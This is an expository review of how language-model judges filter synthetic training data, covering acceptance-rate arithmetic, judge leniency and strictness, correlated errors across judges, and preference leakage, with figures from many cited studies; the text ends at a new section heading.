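# Synthetic data approved by model judges, and how human spot-checks correct the approval

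## How model judges accept synthetic data, and what can go wrong

Synthetic data is material, usually text, that one machine-learning model produces and developers use to train or test another. It replaces examples that people would otherwise have to write. Some of it is faulty, so developers normally filter it before use. In many projects, the filter is a language model that decides whether each item is good enough, and few or no people review the results.

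The generator is the model that writes the candidate items, and the model judge (some papers say validator, verifier or reviewer) is the model that passes or fails them. The acceptance gate is the rule that turns the judge's verdict or score into a decision to keep or discard an item. An item is valid if careful human judgment would find that it meets the dataset's criteria. Whether the gate keeps valid items and discards the others has to be measured, and developers often don't measure it.

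### From seed material to training data

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, used the standard recipe to teach two open models German law. They started with the text of German statutes, split into sections and labelled with the name of the law. For each section, a generator wrote a handful of question-answer pairs at four levels of difficulty, from the plain meaning of a clause to scenarios that draw on several sections. A reviewer model then checked whether the statute text could answer the question, whether it fully supported the answer, and whether the pair repeated another. Discarding every pair that failed any check left 23,905 of 31,777 candidates, or 75%. After training, the larger model, Gemma 3, improved from 36.8% to 76.4% on open questions about the civil code, as graded by another model, and from 67.0% to 75.1% on multiple-choice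 questions, which don't need a model to grade them.

The reviewer accepted all 441 of the hardest pairs, those that combine several sections. Bashir and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer removes noise without suppressing rare material. But a reviewer that could not find the faults in difficult legal reasoning would also accept them all, and their description of the filter includes no lawyers' verdicts to show which explanation is right.

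The method goes back to *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which started from 175 hand-written tasks and used the language model GPT-3 to produce about 52,000 new instructions. It filtered these with simple rules on length, keywords and overlap with existing items. When one author checked 200 results by hand, 54% were valid in every field. A year later, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had the model select the best of its own candidates, a step called self-curation. Rules are still used alongside the judge's score, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three typical stages: removing near-duplicates, removing text to which a reference model assigns low probability, and checking format. But *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) reports that pipelines in which models both propose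 and evaluate the data are now common.

Model judges replaced people in the acceptance step mainly because human labelling is expensive. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) put the human labelling of five models' feedback on 366 short student programs at about 200 hours, and a training set can be a hundred times larger. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also notes that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while model ratings are quick and cheap. It calls the usual justification for the switch ad hoc, because researchers report some measure of agreement between the model and people and go no further. Many do not report even that. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that 46% of those from 2025 used model judges and 43% used human evaluation. Only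 16% of that year's papers compared the judge with people. The survey covers the evaluation of finished systems, so it is at best a hint about data filtering, for which nobody seems to have made a comparable count.

### Four rates and a worked example

Suppose that people have carefully labelled a pool of candidates, and that a share θ of the pool is valid. Sensitivity, s, is the share of valid items that the gate accepts. The false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of invalid items that it accepts (papers often give the true negative rate instead, which is 1 − f). The acceptance rate, q, is the share of all candidates that get through:

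q = sθ + f(1 − θ)

The term sθ is the share of items that are valid and pass, and f(1 − θ) is the share that are invalid and pass. Without human labels, a pipeline measures only q.

*VisionFoundry* (2026) makes synthetic images to train models in visual perception. People checked 140 candidates and found that the gate had accepted 99 valid items and 1 invalid one, and had rejected 10 valid items and 30 invalid ones. So 78% of the candidates were valid (θ = 109/140). The gate accepted 91% of the valid items (s = 99/109), 3% of the invalid ones (f = 1/31), and 71% of all candidates (q = 100/140). This is a good gate, though it keeps its output clean at the expense of about one valid item in eleven.

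The people and the gate agreed on 129 of the 140 items, or 92%. Some of that agreement would have arisen by luck, because both accepted most of what they saw. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two labellers would reach if each kept their own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. Here it is (109/140)(100/140) + (31/140)(40/140) = 0.619. This gives κ = 0.794, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

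All of this requires checking the rejected items as well. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates recordings of agents operating software through its screen, had people check 100 recordings that its verifier had accepted, and they agreed with the verifier on 87 (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). This gives a useful estimate of how much bad data the verifier accepted, but it can't be used to estimate s because nobody checked the recordings the verifier rejected.

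A weaker gate might have s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, close to what Jain and colleagues measured for typical judges of programming feedback. About 7.5% of the items in that data were invalid. Suppose the generator first produces a batch with the same share of invalid items, and later a much worse batch, perhaps after the prompt or topic changes.

| | Good batch | Poor batch |
|---|---|---|
| Valid candidates (θ) | 92.5% | 60% |
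| Valid and accepted (sθ) | 88.8% | 57.6% |
| Invalid and accepted (f(1 − θ)) | 5.6% | 30.0% |
| Acceptance rate (q) | 94.4% | 87.6% |
| Invalid share of accepted items | 6.0% | 34% |

The pass rate falls by 7 points while true quality falls by 32.5. A developer who watches a dashboard of pass rates would probably put the dip down to noise, and a third of the new training data would be bad. The reason is plain once one rewrites the equation as q = f + (s − f)θ. The pass rate responds to quality only in proportion to s − f, which is 0.21 for this gate. For the gate in *VisionFoundry* it is 0.88, and the same decline in quality would have taken some 28 points off the pass rate. (Someone who knows s and f from human labels can also solve the equation for θ, and so correct a reported pass rate.)

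We could not have detected the problem from raw agreement with people either. On the good batch, this gate agrees with careful human labels 90.7% of the time, which looks high, but a gate that accepted everything would agree 92.5% of the time. The problem is visible in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is only 0.24 here.

### When only another model confirms the verdict

Since s and f cannot be determined from q, they require an outside measurement. The central failure in model-approved data is that this measurement is missing. One model accepts an item, and the only confirmation comes from another model. Their agreement would be fairly strong evidence if their errors were independent, but research so far suggests that the errors are not independent.

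*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge whose own answers serve as the key marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. As a result, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family or provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much the errors of ten judges overlap. The average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. (The textbook formula for n equally correlated observations, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives 3.46.) The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier models, including those from different companies, so picking a judge from another vendor helps less than expected.

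Model judges can also agree with each other more often than they agree with people. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both judged about 20,500 responses and agreed on 96.3% of them (κ = 0.942). In a stratified audit of 1,000 responses, they agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.8% and 91.5% respectively (κ = 0.857 and 0.868). About 91% is a decent result, and the gap is only approximate because the samples differ. But using the judges' agreement with each other to estimate their agreement with people would have put the error rate at 3.7%, less than half the 8.5% to 9.2% measured against the annotators.

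*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges built for decisions rather than conversation agreed with ordinary language models more than with the human labels, and that both kinds of model mostly erred in the same places. The data could not establish why. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading, conventions that the raters never wrote down, and disagreement among the raters. Some of these would mean that the human labels are partly at fault, which makes it harder to treat them as the truth.

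A second judge is still useful because it catches mistakes that only the first makes, such as a misread prompt or a broken output format, but it cannot catch mistakes that both make.

### Forms of failure

A lenient gate has a high f. *Judging the Judges* (2024) modelled leniency as the chance that a judge marks an item correct when it is not applying the criteria, and estimated it at 0.99 for Llama 2 70B and 0.87 for Mistral 7B. Leniency is common but not universal, as the estimate for JudgeLM 7B was only 0.19.

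An overly strict gate has a low s. It wastes money by discarding valid items, and it can also narrow the dataset, because the items it discards are unlikely to be a random sample of the valid ones. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that scored general response quality without seeing the source passage. The gate passed only 14% to 45% of the responses that were faithful to their source, depending on the size of the judge.

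Model judges can be both stricter and more lenient than a human on the same task. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models judged whether sources supported a search system's claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the criterion for overstatement more strictly. Compared with the same annotator's judgments, Grok 4.1 Fast missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 6 supported ones.

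A blind spot is a kind of invalid item that the judge regularly accepts. An overall f doesn't reveal it, because f is an average over whatever errors are in the pool. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in about a fifth of their samples. For the two larger generators, the gates caught 82% to 90% of the items that contradicted their source or belonged to the wrong domain, but only 24% to 42% of those with poor instructions. If a pool had equal numbers of contradictions and poor instructions, and the gates caught them at the midpoints of those ranges (86% and 33%), more than four fifths of the surviving errors would be poor instructions. The data would be cleaner on average, but the remaining errors would be much more uniform, which may be worse for a model that learns from repetition.

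Drift is a loss of agreement between judge and people over time, and it has three sources:

- **The judge changes.** A vendor updates the model behind an unchanged name, or a developer edits the prompt.
- **The items change.** A new generator, topic or prompt style brings errors in a different mixture. With the catch rates just given, a pool whose errors are half contradictions and half poor instructions has an f of about 0.41. If poor instructions grow to nine tenths of the errors, f rises to 0.62, although nobody has touched the judge.
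- **The criteria change.** People revise their idea of a good item, in writing or just in their heads, and the judge goes on applying the old one.

In the poor batch in the table above, s and f stayed fixed and only the quality of the candidates fell. In practice s and f are likely to change too, since a generator that gets worse will often get worse in new ways. The correction method of Jain and colleagues assumes that judge rates are stable across generators, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. *SciIntBench* gives some reason for caution, because agreement between judges and people varied with the framing of the prompt. It was lowest for covert requests, as was agreement among the human annotators.

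### How developers check their gates now

Three papers from 2026 show how much practice varies. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) built a dataset to teach an AI agent which files and tools to give the subagents it delegates work to. It started from a collection of Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. The language model GLM-5.2 designed the tasks, carried them out, and in a separate session judged the trajectories on four criteria: a correct deliverable, respect for access limits, real use of the skill, and natural behaviour. It passed 2,871 of the 4,413 trajectories (65%).

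To validate the judge, the researchers drew 100 trajectories at random from the unfiltered set and gave them to GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with the same inputs and criteria. The two models agreed on 91%. Sampling before the filter was the right choice because it includes trajectories the judge rejected. If GPT-6 Sol also accepted about 65%, κ would be near 0.80, well above chance. The paper correctly describes this as a test of sensitivity to the choice of judge, but then cites it to support the filter as a practical mechanism, which is a larger claim. The researchers used no human labels, so s and f remain unknown.

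An experiment in the same paper provides better support. Training without the verification step cut the score on a benchmark of subagent management from 44.6 to 32.8, barely above the untrained model's 30.8, so the filter evidently removed data that would have hurt training. However, a benchmark score cannot show how many of the 2,871 retained trajectories are faulty, or in what way.

In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (Singh, Su and Howard, 2026), GPT-4o wrote step-by-step solutions to questions about database tables, and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept those whose final answer matched the known one. A small human audit of 57 such verdicts found 8 correct answers rejected and 1 incorrect answer accepted. The paper reports 70.37% and 96.67% as "precision", but these percentages fit the error counts only as sensitivity (s = 19/27) and specificity (29/30, so the false-positive rate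 is f = 1/30). On this reading, the judge rejects many correct answers but accepts few incorrect ones. By design, it checks only the final answer, so it also accepts solutions that reach the right result through faulty steps, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

Their other filter looks weaker. GPT-5 judged whether database queries matched the questions attached to them, which cut a candidate test set from 2,258 items to 1,024. People checked 15 accepted and 15 rejected items and agreed with GPT-5 on 70% of them. They would have kept 7 of the rejected items and dropped 2 of the accepted ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that the test set has high precision but loses some recall. That is plausible, but the samples are small. Two errors in 15 accepted items are compatible with anything from about 4% to 38% invalid items in the finished test set. If the audit is representative, GPT-5 also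 rejected about 575 valid items, roughly two fifths of all the valid ones. An audit of a further 30 pairs of solutions found that people and GPT-5-mini gave similar average quality scores. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because averages can match even when individual verdicts differ.

The third case concerns test questions about two technical handbooks. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) noticed that some question-answer pairs were incomplete or made no sense out of context. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate every pair from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10, which cut one set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. Separately, three experts labelled 100 of the pairs, 50 from each handbook, and judged 24 ill-formed. The filter had removed about 71% of those 24, so f is roughly 0.29, plus or minus about 17 percentage points.

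That is a direct human measurement of how often the filter misses a bad pair, which neither a second model nor a benchmark score could have provided. The paper does not report how many good pairs the filter removed, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. The experts found 18% of the first book's sample and 30% of the second's ill-formed, while the filter cut 26% and 32% of the full sets. If it caught 71% of the bad pairs in both books, it also removed about 15% of the good ones.

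## Fourteen models that judged feedback on student programs

For most of the gates described so far, humans checked 140 items or fewer. Jain and colleagues used nearly 6,000 human labels, enough to measure s and f for 14 judges and test several ways of correcting their verdicts.

The study used 366 faulty Python programs that students had written for 69 introductory assignments. Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek each wrote a corrected version of every program and a list of comments tied to line numbers. Each model then judged the comments from all fourteen, including its own. The judge received the assignment, the student's code, the correction, the test results and the comments. It was instructed to list the student's mistakes and then the changes in the correction before labeling each comment valid or invalid, with a short justification.

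Human experts labelled every comment from six of the generators. Labels for GPT-4's comments already existed, and labelling the other five sets took the 200 hours mentioned earlier, a little over two minutes per comment. A comment counted as valid if it identified a real problem or proposed a fix, even if it only suggested tidier code or gave an unnecessary explanation. It was invalid if it was wrong or referred to code the student hadn't written. By this fairly generous standard, 5,520 comments were valid and 453 (about 7.5%) were invalid. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus.

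### How well the judges detected bad feedback

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so s was above 0.96 and f above 0.75. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias". Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid ones, 83.8%. General reputation was a poor guide, since some models that users rate highly in head-to-head comparisons were weak at finding faults.

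Overall accuracy does not show any of this. In the earlier worked example, the typical judge agreed with people less often (90.7%) than a rule that accepts everything (92.5%), and the same arithmetic gives Gemini 2.5 Pro only 81.5%. A developer who picked a judge by accuracy would therefore rank the best detector of invalid items last and using no judge first. When 7.5% of items are invalid, catching every one of them adds at most 7.5 points to accuracy, while wrongly rejecting one in six valid items subtracts about 15.

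Kappa also fails to show which kinds of mistakes a judge makes. It is about 0.24 for the typical judge and 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two make very different mistakes, so s and f have to be reported separately. Kappa does overstate a judge's quality less than raw agreement does. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested judges released up to April 2026 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preferences, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge.

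Some of the leniency may come from the judging prompt, which includes one worked example with the verdict "valid". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the verdicts in such examples for a judge of answers to questions about videos. Examples weighted towards acceptance raised the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while examples equally weighted towards rejection left it close to the consensus. Jain and colleagues did not test other examples, so it is unclear how much a different prompt would reduce the leniency, but it could be a fair amount for a capable judge. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), where models judge edits to charts, four worked examples raised the share of bad edits caught from 64.0% to 84.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 69.6% to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Three smaller models gained less than 5 points or nothing.

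### Votes and vetoes

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each generator's feedback was valid, so they scored each method by its largest error, in percentage points, on the human-labelled generators.

| Method | Largest error | Human labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 | None |
| Majority of 14 judges, raw outputs | 14.8 | None |
| Majority of 14 judges, repaired outputs | 4.8 | None |
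| Veto by any four judges, repaired outputs | 2.8 | To choose the number four |
| Regression without labelled sets | 15.8 | None |
| Regression with five labelled sets | 1.2 | All comments from five generators |

Leniency alone does not explain the largest single-judge error or the largest voting error. The 14 judges estimated that between 75.2% and 97.6% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, when the true figure was 92.8%. The lowest estimate was 17.6 points too low because the judge rejected or failed to label too many comments. Accepting every comment would have produced a largest error of 13.5 points (on GPT-4), smaller than that of the worst judge or the raw majority vote.

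The raw majority vote did badly largely because of formatting. A comment passed only if at least eight judges labelled it valid, so each missing verdict counted as a vote against it. Judges had misquoted the comment, given the line number in another form, or invented labels such as "partially valid", which left 9.7% of the verdicts missing. Approximate text matching and standardised labels reduced the missing share to 3.5%, and the largest error fell from 14.8 to 4.8 points. The majority vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, fewer than some single judges.

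The veto rule rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. A missing verdict does not count as a veto, so gaps in the output do little harm. This rule accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and caught 30.9% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they needed human labels to find that four worked best, so the veto does not replace human checking. In an appendix, they also report a larger error for the rule, 4.4 points, on held-out generators in the unrepaired data.

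A method can estimate the valid share well and still be a poor filter. At the rates just given, the veto wrongly rejects about 250 valid comments and wrongly accepts about 310 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimate is close, but more than two thirds of the invalid comments remain in the accepted set. The cancellation also depends on how good the generator is. If only 60% of the comments were valid, the same rates would produce an estimate of 85%.

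The following comparison applies each rule's rates to the 5,973 labelled comments. It is more useful for filtering training data than the largest error.

| Rule | Valid comments lost | Invalid comments kept | Invalid share of accepted comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Typical single judge | 4% | 75% | 6.0% |
| Veto by any four judges | 4.5% | 69% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 16% | 47% | 4.4% |
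| Veto by any one judge | up to 42% | about 26% | about 3.5% |

The last row is estimated from the share of comments that all 14 judges labelled correctly or incorrectly. Fourteen judges with a four-vote veto clean the data only slightly better than one typical judge. The strictest vote roughly halves the share of bad comments, but it may discard two fifths of the good ones.

### A regression anchored in human labels

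The most accurate method treats the judges' errors as quantities to estimate. For generator i and judge j, it uses the acceptance-rate equation from the previous section with subscripts added:

q<sub>ij</sub> = s<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>i</sub> + f<sub>j</sub>(1 − θ<sub>i</sub>)

Fourteen generators and fourteen judges give 196 observed acceptance rates. The 42 unknowns are one θ for each generator and an s and an f for each judge. The regression fits these unknowns to the observed rates, with a penalty for departing from the values people measured on the labelled generators. Jain and colleagues tried different weights and got the best results when the penalty on the judges' detection of invalid items was ten times the penalty on their acceptance of valid ones.

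The method didn't work without human labels. Its largest error was then 15.8 points, even with 196 observations for 42 unknowns, because different sets of values fit the observations equally well. For example, a judge with s = 0.96 and f = 0.75 accepts 94.4% and 87.6% of the items from two generators whose output is 92.5% and 60% valid. A judge with s = 0.96 and f = 0.54 would accept the same shares if the generators were 96.25% and 80% valid. The same adjustment works for every other judge, so adding judges doesn't remove the ambiguity. Human labels for a single generator remove it in principle, because they determine s and f for every judge.

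In the experiment, the regression matched the best vote with one labelled set and improved with more, reaching an error of 1.2 points with five. Comparing this figure with the veto's 2.8 points slightly favours the regression, because 2.8 is the veto's largest error on any of the six generators. When five of the six labelled generators are used for calibration, only one is left for testing, so the largest error is just the error on that generator, and 1.2 is the average over the six possible choices. But Jain and colleagues also report that with four or more labelled sets, even the least favourable choice of sets beat the best vote, so the regression's advantage seems real.

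Its main assumption is that a judge is equally lenient towards every generator, since the rates s and f depend only on the judge. The veto results suggest that this is only roughly true. If the veto had caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones for every generator, it would have put GPT-4 at 91.9% valid, an error of 5.4 points. The veto's largest error on any generator was 2.8 points, so the judges must have been stricter with GPT-4's comments than with the rest. One possible reason is that a third of GPT-4's invalid comments referred to code that didn't exist, compared with 15% for the other five generators, and a judge that can see the program should spot that kind of mistake relatively easily.

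The regression evidently tolerated this much variation. But the six generators were all between 86.5% and 95.4% valid, and the experiment offers no evidence about one that is much worse or that makes new kinds of mistakes. It is also not cheap. Each labelled set held around 1,000 comments and took some 40 hours. (A later section covers the general formula for correcting an acceptance rate, which needs far fewer labels.)

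### Faults that every judge missed

About a quarter of the invalid comments, roughly 120 to 130, got past all 14 judges. Jain and colleagues report 26% in the text and about 29% in a figure caption, both for the repaired data. If each judge had independently missed 80% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. The judges unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid comments and unanimously accepted 58% of the valid ones.

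No voting rule can catch an error when no judge votes against the item. Sending people only the items on which the judges disagree would miss these errors too.

A likely explanation is that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared every pair of models on the multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

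Having the same developer explains part of this, but on Helm it added only about 2 points to the agreement between two models. A one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than 5 points. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

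Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connected similarity directly to judging. Their measure of similarity has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κ<sub>p</sub> = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities that each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its mark, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models may also be better models, but after the researchers allowed for true accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, all of them significant. For example,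 Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by capability and compared each with models of similar strength from other developers. Stronger models made more similar mistakes. This weakens the hope that better judges will catch the errors other judges miss, though the data show only a correlation and don't explain it.

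Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also found that model judges share errors. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human labels each. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%), and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. Cleverer ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. People also disagree on many of these items, but item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the loss on the main dataset.

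The errors of the strongest models in these comparisons overlap even more. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses about 92% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, according to the formula for correlated observations in the previous section.

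Weaker open models make different mistakes, and adding five of them to a panel of six frontier models raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the enlarged panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone, so the added independence is not clearly worth including poor judges. The best voting rule also varied by task. On eight factuality datasets, a method that picks a rule using a small trusted sample chose plain majority voting every time. The veto's success in the programming study may therefore be limited to tasks where nearly every judge is lenient.

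*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how often language models share the errors of Jev, a judge built as a classifier, which returns probabilities and writes no text. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Juries of several judges were no more accurate than their best member.

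A panel can still be useful, particularly when its members have little in common. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to validate synthetic labels for products in online shops. The 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a second prompt for the same model helped less than adding a model from another family.

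### Judges that favour their own students

Besides sharing errors with the generator, a judge may prefer text that resembles its own, whether or not that text is right. Researchers call this self-preference, and the obvious precaution is to use different models as generator and judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge can still favor a different model's text if that model was trained on the judge's output.

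They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both as teachers and as judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and its answers then trained two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers chose versions of these students that had not yet learned to follow instructions, to limit traces of other teachers. The students of two teachers, A and B, then competed on two sets of questions (500 and 805), with each teacher in turn as judge. The leakage score is

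½ × [(w<sub>AA</sub> − m<sub>A</sub>)/m<sub>A</sub> + (w<sub>BB</sub> − m<sub>B</sub>)/m<sub>B</sub>]

Here w<sub>AA</sub> is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and m<sub>A</sub> is the average of the win rates that judges A and B give that student. The terms for B are defined the same way. A value of zero means the two judges treat the students alike.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. For a student with an average win rate of 50%, this corresponds to a win rate of about 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the other one. The Qwen students of the same teachers scored 27.9%. For Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students, and for GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). The score only measures differences between judges, so a score near zero could mean either that neither judge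 is biased or that both have the same preferences.

The size of the effect depended on how closely judge and teacher were related, and on how the student learned:

| Condition (Mistral students) | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge and teacher are the same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
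| Student learned only from the teacher's preferences between pairs of responses | 5.2% |
| Student saw examples in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The score also rose with the share of the teacher's data in the training mixture, with no safe threshold. The judges could not have favoured their students knowingly, because they identified the students' answers about as often as they would have by guessing. But a small trained classifier could tell the answers of the three groups of students apart 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Style and format seem to matter most. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features.

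The bias is hard to remove in practice. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student model of GPT-4, and measured how much more often GPT-4 as judge erred in the student model's favour than against it. The difference was 17.8 points. Neither warning the judge in the prompt nor paraphrasing the answers reduced it, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the scores using a separate held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

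These experiments evaluated student models after training, and none of them filtered training data. If a judge has the same preference when it decides which training items to accept, it would approve faulty items written in a familiar style. A generator trained on the judge's output would also benefit, even if the two models had different names. This seems likely, but it is an inference.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect. This is severe leniency, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the models favoured their own answers or would have been as lenient with any model's. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) concluded that judges weren't lenient towards models from their own provider, because each judge agreed least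 with the experts about those models. That conclusion is plausible because the judges were strict overall, but it isn't certain, since leniency can also lower agreement.

### Measurements on newer judges

The programming study covers only one domain, and Jain and colleagues leave others to future work. The models it tested were released between 2023 and 2025, and all have since had several successors. Nobody appears to have repeated the full design with current models, but other studies from 2026 partly address whether the findings still hold.

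Newer judges are far better on some tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, mark 600 answers to very difficult questions. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the judges were given the correct answers, which a judge of open-ended feedback never has. For 553 of the 600 items, the reference label was also the verdict that at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed on. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as correct, so the study can't detect the kind of error that every judge in the programming study made.

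In the same experiment, accuracy was a poor indicator of whether a model's errors were mostly false acceptances or false rejections. The share of errors that were false acceptances differed by up to 56 percentage points between models, and detailed prompts lowered it by 29 percentage points. A developer who replaces one accurate judge with another could therefore change approval from lenient to strict without seeing any change in accuracy.

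Leniency persists where the judge has to notice that something is missing. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Most accepted nearly everything, though a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was stricter. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success, and this accounted for two thirds of all errors. On questions about Arabic culture, *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five frontier judges scored answers 2.0 to 6.6 points above human experts, while GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points below. These errors are much smaller than those in the programming study, although errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average score.

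Legal research produced the opposite result. In *Legal Research Bench*, GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items and the majority of experts passed 67.7%. Claude and Gemini judges were stricter and wrongly rejected more than three items for each one they wrongly accepted. Strictness was more extreme in *VerifierBench* (2026), where 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. These programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result. This doesn't contradict the leniency of ordinary judges, because writing a checking program is a different task from judging an item directly, but it shows that replacing the judge with code can make the checks too strict instead of too lenient.

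*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, concludes that model-based ones lean towards acceptance, with exceptions. One language model in the review accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Another, trained specifically to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. A judge's leniency probably depends on the model, prompt and task together, so a developer has to measure it for each combination.

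Researchers still use these judges to rate feedback on student programs, despite their poor results on that task. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), GPT-4.1, one of the fourteen judges above, rated 409 of 442 pieces of feedback (92.5%) as helpful. A judge with the typical rates from the programming study would accept between 75% and 96% of any set of feedback, depending on its quality, so 92.5% is weak evidence that the feedback was good. The researchers also generated test cases intended to expose students' errors, and checked them by running them. They found that 66% were valid, 24% failed even the correct solution, and 10% exposed no error.

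## A text-to-SQL pipeline whose judge rejected good data

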